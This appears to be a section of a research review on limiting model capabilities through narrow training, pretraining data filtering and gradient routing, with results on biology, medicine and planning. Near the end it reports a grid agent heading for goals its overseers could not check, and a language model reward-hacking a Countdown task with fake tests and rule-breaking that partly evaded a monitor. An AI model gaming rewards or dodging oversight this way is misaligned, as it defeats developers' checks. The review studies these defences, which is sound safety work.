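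The experiment is also weaker evidence for broad training than it may seem, because the networks needed practice only on the parts of the composite task. The company might therefore be able to train its code model on only the parts of code repair, but negotiation requires most of those parts too.

### What narrow training leaves behind

AlphaZero's inputs and outputs limit how its network can be used, but little can be inferred from them about what the network has learned. Someone with the weights could replace the first and last layers and train the rest on another subject. If narrow training had taught the network nothing of wider use, the modified network would learn the new subject no faster than one with random weights.

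Lu and colleagues ran an early version of this test. They trained a transformer only on a memory task. The model saw five strings of 1,000 bits, then a copy of one of them with about half its bits hidden, and had to restore the hidden bits. They then froze its main layers, trained new outer layers for other tasks, and compared it with a frozen network with random weights and with frozen GPT-2.

| Test (% correct) | Random weights | Memory task only | Ordinary text |
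|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.7 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Small photographs | 61.7 | 62.6 | 68.2 |
| Nested list operations | 34.3 | 35.4 | 38.4 |
| Protein folds | 9.3 | 7.8 | 12.7 |

The large apparent gain on digits from memory training is probably an artefact of the learning rate. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) reran the random and text-trained networks on all these tests except proteins, and found that Lu and colleagues should have tried several learning rates instead of one. With a better rate, the frozen random network scored 98.0% on digits, which leaves almost no room for earlier training to help. Rothermel and colleagues also overturned Lu and colleagues' main claim, that a frozen language model can match a network trained fully on the new task. Text training still helped on some tasks when they let all the weights change.

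Recent experiments give much stronger evidence that narrow training can help a network with later learning. Researchers first train the network on sequences that a simple program generates, which contain no words or facts, and then on ordinary data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that training first on balanced brackets raised a small transformer's later score from 10% to 98% on a test of retrieving an item from a long list. In larger models, after a brief warm-up on other generated sequences, the network reached its usual loss with 55% of the normal amount of web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the maths. Shuffling the warm-up sequences in the small-model tests removed the benefit, so it came from the structure of the sequences.

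Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, warmed up language models on sequences of grids whose coloured cells change by a rule. Each sequence has a new random rule, which the model has to work out from the earlier grids to predict the next one. This warm-up cut the perplexity of a model with 3 billion weights by about 6% on web text, and it worked better than a warm-up on ten times as much ordinary text. The effect on reasoning was much smaller, with the share of school maths problems solved rising from 36.6% to 37.9% when the model had 32 attempts at each.

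The benefit of this kind of warm-up can last through later training. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model on formal proofs and then on about 100 billion tokens of text. It scored 87.4% on a set of language tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model with no warm-up and 76.8% for one warmed up on sorting and similar procedures. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) reports that a warm-up on abstract symbols also improves how networks later learn to classify photographs.

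*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to planning. The warm-up used a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. The network had to give the stack's contents after a series of instructions. For example, after "add A, add B, remove one, add C", the stack holds A and C. Models with 135 million and 360 million weights then trained on web text and on questions that take several steps. The warm-up improved their answers by up to 3.9 points out of 100. It helped consistently when each step depended on the answer to the one before, but not when the model had to compare separate facts.

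Small changes to the warm-up had large effects. In a queue, the first item added comes off first, so the same instructions leave B and C. Models warmed up on queues did worse on the questions than models with no warm-up. This would be hard to guess from a description of the two tasks, which suggests that builders can't easily predict what a model will learn from a narrow domain.

The difference doesn't show up in loss either. The larger stack-trained model was slightly worse at predicting web text than an otherwise identical model without the stack training, but it was better at chains of questions on two of the three benchmarks. A compute ratio depends on loss, so it might not reflect such a skill at all.

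The effect in these results is weaker than carry-over, because a network trained only on stacks can't answer a question in English, and its advantage appears only after it has learned English from billions of tokens. Following a chain of facts also isn't planning, since the question fixes the steps and the model never has to choose among them. Narrow training therefore still produces a narrow system, as long as the builder keeps the weights private.

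Leaked weights may give an attacker a head start on training a broader model. Shinnick and colleagues found that the stack task helped most when it came before the text and not at all when it came afterwards, and an attacker extending a specialist would also be adding broad training after narrow training. But anyone with the resources to teach a chess network English would do better to download an open general model, which can already use it.

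### Which domains a builder can close off

This method suits domains where software can simulate the results of actions, the actions form a fixed list, and the work needs no language.

| Domain | Simulator | Fixed list of actions | Possible without language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Exact | Yes | Yes |
| Driving | Approximate | Yes | Largely |
| Code repair | Exact (run the tests) | No | Only in part |
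| Negotiation | None | No | No |

Code repair has a better simulator than driving does, because a computer can run the patched program and report what happens. But a model that can write any code has no closed set of actions, which makes the output the difficult part, since code can express almost anything, even a negotiation.

The company could limit the possible actions itself by building a repair tool that reads only the program and its failing tests, and that can only make edits from a fixed list, such as swapping two arguments or changing the limit of a loop. The tool could learn from scratch as AlphaZero did, with passing tests in place of won games. Random edits almost never fix a hard bug, so the tool would need to start with easy ones, which a program could make by breaking working code. Such a tool might plan long series of edits very well, but it would be unable to plan anything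 outside the code.

The model would also be a much weaker product than the company set out to build. It could not read a customer's complaint or tell from a function's name what the function should do. Tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, and most of a programmer's other requirements are written in English. To read them, a model has to learn from a large amount of ordinary text, and the company can then choose only which text to leave out.

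## Filtering general training data

A code model that has to read English can still learn from a huge collection of web text after the company filters out the pages about deals. The builder trains a classifier on labelled examples to score how likely each document, or each token, is to belong to the forget set, then removes whatever scores above a chosen threshold. The builder pretrains the model on the remaining text in the ordinary way, usually adding text from a larger pool so that it trains on as much text as an unfiltered model. The builder then tests the filtered and unfiltered models on the forget set and the retain set, since filtering can fail to remove the targeted knowledge or can weaken the model on related subjects. Researchers who train models with removable modules also use such a filtered model as a baseline.

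### What a filter discards and what it misses

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on the subject. The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. The builder can then discard the flagged documents or pass them to a second stage, a small language model fine-tuned to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology.

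Two numbers describe the errors of such a filter. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really belong to the forget set, and recall is the share of the forget set that the filter flags. On a test collection of 30,330 documents, the blocklist had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%, which implies roughly these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 10,616 | 193 | 10,809 |
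| Everything else | 13,500 | 6,021 | 19,521 |

The blocklist misses very little hazardous material, but it discards more harmless documents than hazardous ones. The test is difficult for the blocklist because many of the harmless documents are biology papers or web pages that the blocklist had already flagged.

The blocklist's precision is probably even lower on ordinary web text, because hazardous biology is so rare there. The main training collection had about 410 million documents, and the blocklist flagged 34.5 million of them, or 8.42%. O'Brien and colleagues had the second stage review the flagged documents and remove only those it scored above 0.5, which came to 3.9 million, or 0.94% of the collection. If the second stage classified these documents correctly, the blocklist's precision on web text was 0.94/8.42, or about 11%. Used alone, the blocklist would then have discarded about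 31 million harmless documents, eight for each hazardous one. At a recall of 98%, it would also have missed about 70,000 hazardous documents.

The second stage cannot catch hazardous documents that the blocklist misses, because it reviews only what the blocklist has flagged. Lowering its threshold removes more of the flagged documents, both hazardous and harmless. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much, so for most of their work with the second stage they set the threshold at 0.0105. At that setting, a single passage with slightly more than a 1% chance of being hazardous was enough to remove a document.

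### Hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more science and more examples of following instructions. They tested the models on hazardous biology with multiple-choice questions that had four options each. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the option to which it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

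| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General tests (average of four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist and second stage | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. The remaining ten points with the options shown may come partly from ruling out implausible answers. General ability hardly changed even when the blocklist was the only filter, so the harmless documents it removed seem to have been easy to replace. Low precision is therefore acceptable when the subject is rare and the web is large.

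The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and report that they were more than ten times as resistant as models treated after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore any of the knowledge. They concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could run a few thousand more. They expect the shortage of good material to be the real obstacle, and point out that the benchmark and its papers cost over $200,000 to assemble. A company that filters out negotiation can't rely on such a shortage, because books and transcripts about deals are cheap.

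Additional training steps can strengthen the effect of filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that deliberately raised the model's loss on medical text. At 1 billion weights, an attacker training the model on medical papers needed over 20 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss as they did when the data was only filtered. This result is also about knowledge of a subject.

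### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment covering chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. At a filtering threshold of 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%.

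Guessing scores 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, code, maths or prose at this threshold, although maths scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

It is hard to tell from this experiment how much filtering can remove, because even the unfiltered model had little of the targeted knowledge. The questions came from the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues had to repair, and on its biology questions, always picking the longest answer would have scored higher than either of Anthropic's models. The experiment also did not include retraining.

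Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers is more useful to a builder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model working from written instructions, was the most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. When Chen and colleagues used the large model to double-check what the small one flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect the classifiers' test was to blame, since it used documents written by language models, which differ from real web pages. A builder who picks a classifier by its test score alone could easily pick the wrong one, and the only way to find out is to train a model on the data the classifier leaves.

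### Filtering single tokens

An article about greenhouse farming may mention salmonella in one sentence. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the mention of salmonella. Rathi and Radford found that this difference matters a lot for medicine. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, and 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

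The paper tests two ways of filtering a token. Loss masking lets the model read the token as context but does not train it to predict the token. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. This takes away some context but prevents the model from learning about medical words while predicting the text that follows them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to reach the same loss on medical text as the largest model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the largest trained with document filtering. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse at biology but no worse at other sciences or the humanities.

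Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford explain this by how loss falls as compute $C$ grows. Roughly, for the unfiltered and filtered models,

$$L_{\text{unfiltered}} = a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{filtered}} = b\,C^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta < \alpha$$

The smaller exponent means that a filtered model gains less on medical text from each increase in compute. Let $C'$ be the compute at which an unfiltered model has the same loss as a filtered model with compute $C$. Setting the two losses equal and solving for $C'$ gives

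$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

The last exponent is negative, so the ratio shrinks as the models grow. If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, 100 times as much compute would cut the ratio to a tenth of its original value.

The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, and their largest model was very small by 2026 standards. Larger filtered models also needed a smaller fraction of their pretraining compute to catch up with unfiltered ones. That fraction fell much faster with size for models that had undergone unlearning instead, and at 1.8 billion weights an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo a leading unlearning method.

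The results also depend on accurate labels and on filtering from early in training. When Rathi and Radford flipped a few labels at random, filtering became much less effective. Starting the filtering only after the first 40% of training made it about ten times less effective. A weak classifier can still work if the builder lowers its threshold until it catches nearly all the unwanted text, because a large enough model can learn the retained subjects from the remaining text.

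The wrong answers give some idea of what the models lost. Asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it compared temperatures below freezing. These answers are fluent, and they have the form of an explanation, with causes and distinguishing signs. They lack the facts. (Some other answers simply repeated themselves, so filtering did not always leave fluent speech about medicine intact.)

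### Facts supplied in the prompt

If a filtered model lacks only the facts, a user can supply them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A method applied after training blocked such answers, but none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

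O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in front of them, so the test measures reading more than expert reasoning. It shows that the models could use an excluded fact once it was supplied, but not that they could have planned an experiment with it. Still, the filter removed documents by subject, and the models learned to reason from the rest, so there is little reason to think that filtering weakened their reasoning.

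This is an advantage for some developers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the dangerous facts in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. But it doesn't help a company that wants a model that can't negotiate, because a user who wants help with a deal usually has the facts already and can supply them.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, went much further by training a model only on English text from before 1931. The model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. It scored similarly to a twin trained on modern web text on language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge, partly because some questions were about later events.

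Levine and colleagues then showed talkie and smaller models of the same kind a few Python functions and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, and the share solved rose slowly with model size. They were still far behind models trained on the web, and every correct program was either a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

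So leaving out a whole domain removed most of the capability, at least in a model of this size. But talkie apparently learned from text unrelated to computers that undoing a step means reversing it, and could apply the idea to code after seeing a few examples. The date filter was imperfect, which weakens this evidence. Talkie's outputs include a few details about the Second World War and the United Nations, so some modern text got into its training data, and some of that text could have been code.

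### Attempts to filter by skill or behaviour

A filter needs something in the data that marks what to remove. For biological sequences, this can be the species. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). For medicine, the mark is the vocabulary. A skill rarely has such a clear mark, so Rathi and Radford's classifier detects medical knowledge instead of medical capability. They call filtering a blunt instrument for this reason, and say that an ideal filter would remove exactly the tokens that improve the unwanted capability.

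Besides Marosi and Antal's chess models, which trained on games without checks, the closest work to filtering by skill comes from linguistics. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes Filtered Corpus Training, which removes every sentence containing a certain grammatical construction from the training data and then tests whether the model can still handle that construction. One filter removes all sentences whose subject includes a prepositional phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet are missing". If the trained model still prefers "are" to "is" in such sentences, it must have learned the rule from simpler sentences.

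These filters can remove very little text. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), the filter for words such as "herself" removed only 0.067% of sentences. But it can be hard to decide which sentences to remove. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) rebuilt an earlier set of filters and closely matched the share of text that each one marked, except for the passive voice, where the new filter marked 4.30% and the original 2.67%. The decision is probably harder for an ability such as planning, which has no standard definition like the one grammar books give for the passive.

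That study also uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output, to find the examples that models learn from when the obvious ones are gone. Chen and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both suggest a similar way to choose what to filter. The company would write a set of planning problems, estimate which training examples help a model solve them, and remove those, without having to define planning in advance. But if the helpful examples included most of the debugging sessions, the method would only confirm that the company can't remove the planning examples without removing the debugging sessions too.

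Other researchers have filtered by behaviour, with poor results. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion weights whose developers had removed toxic and harmful text from its training data. It resisted retraining only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and examples in the prompt more easily led it to give harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on knowledge because precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas being rude or obliging requires no particular facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and leaves open whether filtering can limit harmful capabilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and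 defending computers.

Like a behaviour, planning does not come from a small set of documents, which is the property O'Brien and colleagues' explanation depends on. It is not a behaviour in this sense, though, because a model can be willing to plan and do it badly.

Two proposals come closer to filtering out planning. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work, and Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about how developers test and monitor models. Neither team has tried it. Such a filter might well keep a model from knowing about a particular test or trick, but it would not remove the model's general ability to plan, and a model that found out about the test in some other way could plan around it. No published study appears to have tried to filter planning out of general text.

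### What a planning filter would remove

Recall that is excellent for filtering out a rare subject is quite poor for a common skill. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' collection involve some planning. A filter with the blocklist's recall of 98% would miss about 3.7 million of them. That is nearly as many documents as the collection seems to have contained on hazardous biology before filtering, and the unfiltered model learned enough from those to score well above chance.

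The filter would also have to discard at least 200 million documents. The builder could not easily replace them, because fresh text from the web would contain just as much planning. Removing single tokens would keep more of the text, but it is hard to tell which tokens to remove. If the planning were removed from the sentence "We'll ship the small order first, so they can test it before they pay for the rest," it would say only that somebody will ship a small order. Text filtered this way would hardly ever give a reason for doing one thing before another. A model trained only on it would probably struggle to follow instructions with several steps, to explain why a character in a story lied, or to guess what a customer was trying to do when the program crashed, which is part of repairing code.

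A very low threshold would not help the company either. Aggressive filtering worked for medicine because it removed a larger share of the medical text than of the text Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. For a code model, a good planning filter would do the reverse, because debugging sessions contain more explicit planning than most other writing and would be among the first documents removed.

The company could exempt code from the filter. The training data would then contain little about people's plans, but the model would still learn to plan from thousands of bug fixes. The model that Ren and colleagues trained on code also improved at mathematics, but it had been through ordinary pretraining, so it doesn't show how far planning would transfer in a model that learned it only from code. To find out, somebody would have to filter a large dataset for planning, train a model on what was left,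 and test it on negotiations with a full briefing in the prompt.

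## Gradient routing and removable modules

Filtering training data removes whole documents, so a filter that removes text about planning also removes whatever else that text could have taught. Gradient routing keeps every document but controls which weights each one can change. If a developer could confine everything its model learns about deals to one small part of the network, it could train on the whole web and then delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method and tested it on language models, image networks and an agent that moves around a grid.

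### Masking the backward pass

In the forward pass of training, the network makes a prediction. In the backward pass, the software works back from the loss to find the gradient for each weight. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a mask at chosen points in the backward pass. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through and a mask of 0 stops it. The developer can choose different masks for each document or even each token.

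A network with two hidden units is enough to show the effect. Both units read the input $x$, and the network adds up their outputs:

$$y = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2, \qquad h_1 = w_1 x, \qquad h_2 = w_2 x$$

Suppose $x = 2$, $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 0.25$, and that $v_1$ and $v_2$ stay at 1. The output is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the right answer is 2.5 and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(y - 2.5)^2$, the gradient is −2 for both $w_1$ and $w_2$. Ordinary training therefore raises both weights equally until the output is right. With a mask of 0 on $h_1$, only $w_2$ changes.

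| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output | Output without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| After ordinary training | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| After routed training | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Both trained networks give the right answer. After ordinary training, deleting unit 2 removes only half of the improvement, because the other half is in unit 1. Routed training leaves unit 1 unchanged, so deleting unit 2 removes all of the improvement.

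Cloud and colleagues define the masked gradient for a network of any shape. Let $a$ be the output of one step of the calculation, and let $b$ run over the later steps that use $a$ directly. Then

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} a} = \sum_{b} \alpha_{ab} \, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} b} \, \frac{\partial b}{\partial a}$$

where $\alpha_{ab}$ is the mask on the connection from $a$ to $b$ for the current example. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. The masks can also take fractional values, which slow learning without stopping it.

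### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues remove a subject from a language model with a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They add new neurons to some layers of an untrained network, train it while routing the forget set to those neurons, and then delete them. A very short round of training on the retain set then repairs some of the damage from the deletion.

The researchers tested this on a transformer with 28 million weights and a set of simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland, a fifth of the total. When all of these stories were labeled, data filtering was the most robust method. When some of the labels were missing, the routed model lost more of its ability to predict forest stories than a filtered one did, even after retraining on 64 of them. It also got worse at predicting the other stories, and this loss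 grew as the researchers routed more text.

In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues targeted virology in a model with 700 million weights. They routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then retrained the model on web text for 32 steps and on two of the biology papers for up to 20. After retraining, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology papers, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

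That difference is modest. The loss on biology papers was still 0.17 above the original when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the deleted neurons had evidently learned about virology beyond those tokens.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues explain this spread by absorption, in which the part of a network assigned to labelled examples tends to learn from similar unlabelled ones too. Suppose a developer routes half of the virology papers to a module and fails to label the other half. The module learns to predict virology terms from the labelled papers. Because it also runs on unlabelled papers, it predicts much of their text correctly, and the small remaining error gives the rest of the network little to learn. Similarly, once unit 2 in the two-unit network has brought the output to 2.5, a second copy of the example produces no error, so neither weight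 changes even without a mask.

Filtering, by contrast, can't make up for the documents it misses, because the network still learns from them. If absorption is reliable, a developer could label only the clearest examples of a subject. This would be valuable for planning, since nobody knows how to label every example of it.

In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

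Absorption depends on keeping the module switched on while the network trains on unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design that gives each domain its own module, runs only one module at a time. In the forest experiment, the unlabelled forest stories went to the general module, so the forest module could not absorb them. Deleting the forest module improved DEMix's predictions on forest stories, because the general module had been trained on many more stories.

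### Masking weights instead of activations

The masks in the two-unit network sit on the activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, so they don't block the gradient for unit 1's outgoing weight, $v_1$. That gradient is the error times $h_1$, which at the start is −1 × 1 = −1. In a real network, where $v_1$ can change too, an example routed to unit 2 would still alter it. Blocking the gradient at $h_1$ would also distort the signal that reaches any earlier layers.

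Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems with a variant called selective gradient masking. For text in the forget set, they compute every gradient normally, then set to zero the gradients for weights outside the forget part of the network. That part includes an attention head as well as neurons in each layer. For text they are confident belongs in the retain set, they switch the forget part off, which teaches the rest of the network to work without it. The remaining text runs through the whole network and can change any weight.

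Researchers measured how much Spanish leaked past the masks by trying to remove it from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run they hid the labels on 144 million tokens, or 20% of the Spanish text. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on the same English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. With filtering, the share would be 100% by definition, because all the unlabelled Spanish would stay in the training data. The share that leaked past the masks shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

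Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They turned off all the masks in a trained model and measured how strongly each example would change each part. Spanish text would change the forget part much more than English text would, as expected if absorption had occurred. But Spanish would also change the rest of the network almost as much as English would, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suspect that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size.

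In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. The forget part consisted of 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. After it was deleted, the model was worse at biology than either of the two models they had trained on filtered data for comparison. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, its performance was between theirs. It also became slightly worse at general subjects, as if it had been trained with 5% or 6% less compute (the paper gives both figures).

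Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model until it was as good at biology as a model that had never lost any.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The Wikipedia collection contained about 137 million tokens of biology in total, so the masked model had to relearn most of the subject. Some of its resistance to relearning came from being slightly worse at everything. Compared with models from earlier in the filtered runs that were equally weak on general subjects, it relearned biology at about the same rate as the model trained without biology. Masking therefore seems to match filtering here, with a small loss of general ability.

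### Modules that a developer can switch off

Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), starts with an ordinary transformer. In each layer, beside the usual bank of neurons, it adds a smaller bank for each removable domain. The output of this part of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

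where $E_1$ is the core module, the other $E_i$ are the removable ones, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether module $i$ is on. The core module is always on. The attention heads and the tables that turn tokens into numbers have no removable counterparts, so every domain shares them.

Three settings control the training. The auxiliary factor, $p_{\text{af}}$, multiplies how often the network trains on each removable domain. On virology text, for example, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the virology module always learns from it. The auxiliary spread, $p_{\text{as}}$, is the probability that the shared parts also learn from that text. Core robustness, $p_{\text{cr}}$, is the probability that, on general text, a randomly chosen module contributes to the prediction and learns alongside the core. This prepares the core to work with or without the modules.

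The main experiment set $p_{\text{as}}$ to 0.5, so about half of the virology batches changed the shared parts of the model as well as the virology module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by saying that only the virology module can learn from virology text. Roland and colleagues' tests on children's stories show why they let the shared parts change too. The figures are compute ratios, where 1 means as good as a model trained on everything.

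| | Shared parts never learn from removable topics ($p_{\text{as}} = 0$) | Shared parts always learn from them ($p_{\text{as}} = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Core stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topics kept | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topics removed | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Topics removed, after a relearning test | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Letting the shared parts learn from a topic makes the model better at everything, including the topic the developer wants to remove, so no setting gives both the best general performance and the most complete removal. With an intermediate setting of 0.3, GRAM scored 0.77 on removed topics and 0.86 after the relearning test, almost the same as models that had never seen those topics.

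The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and a removable module for each of its four optional datasets, such as virology and Lisp. Deleting a module was about as effective as filtering its domain out of the training data, and general performance stayed near that of the ordinary model. One training run yields all 16 combinations of capabilities, while filtering would need a separate run for each. A company that wants only one narrow model gains little, because filtering also takes one run in that case.

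A simpler method did about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on the core data alone, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each domain. An adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much thinner matrices, so a developer can remove the domain by dropping the correction. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four domains together, GRAM's virology score held steady, but the adapters interfered with one another. Swapping the two kinds of module between the training methods made little difference in a smaller model, so the training matters more than the shape of the module.

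GRAM had a clearer advantage when some labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels when training a model with 400 million weights and let every module learn from the unlabelled text. After they deleted the modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled virology papers as general text. However, GRAM's core score was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

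Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but have not tested that explanation. They also chose which labels to omit without regard to the documents' content, but a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document, such as a negotiation that the text never describes as one. A module can absorb these only if they resemble the examples that the classifier catches.

Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, larger models had lower compute ratios on removed domains and recovered less in the relearning test, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The two largest sizes each had only one training run. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the capabilities they are supposed to lack.

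### Two goals in one agent

All of these experiments remove knowledge of particular subjects. Cloud and colleagues tested something closer to planning by training an agent with RL on a five-by-five grid, with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. The agent moves one square at a time until it reaches either of them or runs out of moves. The researchers want it to go to the diamond, but they can check which one it reached in only some of the games. The agent can see in advance which squares they can check.

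Rewards alone work badly here. Cloud and colleagues penalised the agent for reaching a ghost when they could check, and rewarded it for finishing in all other cases. The agent learned to avoid ghosts they could check and head for nearby ones they couldn't.

For the routed version, they gave the agent two small networks, one for each goal, and a gate that sets how much each contributes to the next move. When they could see that the agent had reached a diamond, only the diamond network learned from the game, and the gate learned to favour it. They treated ghosts the same way. When they couldn't check, every part learned as usual. After training, they switched off the ghost network, and the agent went mostly for diamonds. With checks on 5% of squares, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as many checks.

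This is the nearest published case to confining goal-directed behaviour in a removable module, but it separates only the agent's targets, not its ability to reach them. Finding a path to a ghost takes the same skill as finding a path to a diamond, and the diamond network still has that skill after the ghost network is removed. A little retraining would presumably make it seek ghosts.

The experiment suggests that one system can hold two copies of a skill, each tied to its own goal. This was easy to arrange on a grid because the two networks each received the whole board and shared only a final layer. It would probably be harder in a language model, where two planners would share nearly all of their understanding of language.

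### A bad habit in a language model

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to RL on much larger models to stop reward hacking, in which a model gets reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Their method freezes an existing model and adds two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack, it updates only the adapter to be deleted. Unflagged attempts update both.

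In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion weights played the number game Countdown, writing each answer as code along with a test of that code. It could cheat by writing a test that any code would pass, or by breaking the rule that it must use each number once. The monitor detected only the fake tests. When Ward and colleagues penalised whatever the monitor flagged, the model stopped writing fake tests but broke the number rule in about 26% of its attempts. With routing, it used fake tests in up to 38% of attempts during training, and deleting the second adapter brought all cheating close to zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

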